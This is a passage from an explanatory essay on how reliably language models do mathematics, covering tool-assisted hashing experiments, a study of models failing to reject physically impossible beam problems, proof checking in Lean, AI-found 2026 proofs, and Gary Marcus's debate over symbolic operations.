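Pai and Xian ran their MD5 test with exact programs in place of the voting copies. With one of the two companies that hosted the model, 34 runs produced a code, 21 of them correct. Another 71 runs ended without one, partly because the researchers had abandoned some of them during development. In the failed runs, the model had given the programs a wrong number, most often after mixing up the order of the four it was keeping track of, and the programs themselves made no mistakes. Success also fell sharply when the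 researchers removed the model's earlier reasoning from the text it could read, so the model still needed its written working even with exact tools.

A model can even calculate everything correctly and still give a bad answer. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, asked 12 models for four quantities describing a steel beam under a given load. Some loads would have made the beam collapse, leaving one quantity without a valid value, so the model should have marked those problems "cannot solve". When asked separately for only the collapse limit, Claude Opus 5 calculated it precisely every time, but it rejected only 1 of the 20 problems with loads beyond that limit. In one reply, it stated that the load was beyond the limit and still marked the problem "solved".

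A calculator could not have fixed this failure, because the model already had the right number. Changing the question did help. When Yang and Wang asked only whether a load was possible, Opus 5 rejected every impossible design in a new set, including designs it had accepted when it had to give a full answer. An unstated engineering assumption in the original problems explains little of the failure. Most of the impossible beams become possible under another reading of that assumption, but Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of 20 when the researchers stated it explicitly. Newer models did far better. In the main tests, which also included spinning disks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems, and GPT-6 Astra rejected 69. None of the three rejected a valid problem.

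### Checking every step of a proof

A calculator can confirm that 0 + 95 = 95, but it can't confirm that 0 + a = a for every whole number a. That takes a proof. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, with a small core program that tests each step against fixed rules of logic. In Lean, two rules define addition of whole numbers:

a + 0 = a

a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1

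The statement 0 + a = a is not one of these rules, but it follows from them. The first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. If the statement holds for some number a, then the second rule gives 0 + (a + 1) = (0 + a) + 1 = a + 1, so it also holds for the next number. It therefore holds for every number. Lean accepts this argument because every step follows from a rule, and would reject it if a step were missing or wrong. The proof covers infinitely many cases, whereas tests on example sums can always miss an exception.

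Lean checks a proof the same way regardless of how it was found. If a network produced a thousand faulty attempts by loose association and then one valid proof, only the valid one would pass. The reliability of an accepted proof therefore depends on Lean's core program and the rules it applies, not on the procedure inside the network.

The checker cannot confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who overlooks this can get a valid proof of the wrong claim. A person still has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

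AI systems now produce major mathematics that computers can check in this way. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, and that a computer-checked proof shows that speeds can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted, computer-checkable proof that this can happen without any outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). Both proofs can be valid, but they prove different theorems, which a reader can see only by reading the statements.

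Models have also become very good at problems where only the final answer counts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched, and that Epoch declared it saturated 14 months later. Problems this hard require long chains of correct reasoning, so the model must have kept its errors from building up. The score does not show how much of that came from the network itself and how much from written working or code.

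### Do networks need symbolic operations?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks lack the operations that symbolic programs apply in the same way to any value of a variable. In *Math is hard* (2023), he discusses a two-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. It got about 85% of five-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Marcus concluded that it was generalising from similar examples and had never found the multiplication algorithm that any pocket calculator contains. He wrote that "some kind of hybrid may well work", but that language models on their own were stuck.

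The opposing view is that a model can do reliable mathematics with learned procedures if it can write out its working, use tools and check its results. On this view, the network does not need built-in symbolic operations, just as a mathematician's brain does not need a built-in calculator.

Marcus's claim that networks never learn an exact procedure was too strong. Nanda and colleagues' small network answers every modular sum correctly, and Cho and colleagues' networks added numbers many times longer than those in their training data. But Cho and colleagues lined up the columns in advance, which partly supports Marcus's view that training on examples is not enough. His criticism also held up for arithmetic that large language models do in a single step, at least through 2025.

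A model that doesn't follow the rules of arithmetic internally may still be reliable if it writes out its working. Adding 2,000 numbers at once is unlike anything in its training text, but adding the next number to a running total is an ordinary small sum. A procedure learned from similar examples may be accurate enough for each step, even if it would fail on the whole problem at once.

The proofs of 2026 fit both positions. Marcus can point out that a symbolic program checked them, which makes the whole system a hybrid of the kind he thought might work. Defenders of learned procedures can point out that networks found the arguments and that human mathematicians use the same checkers. The results show that the symbolic part can be outside the network, even for some of the hardest problems in mathematics, but not that a network could do without it.

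The share of proposed proofs that the checker rejected would be more informative. If it rejected very few, the networks were already reliable and the checker mainly provided certainty. If it rejected nearly all of them, most of the reliability came from the checker. Pai and Xian's voting experiment bears more directly on the dispute, because language models did all of its arithmetic. Ordinary code still counted the votes and passed the results along, so that system was also a hybrid.
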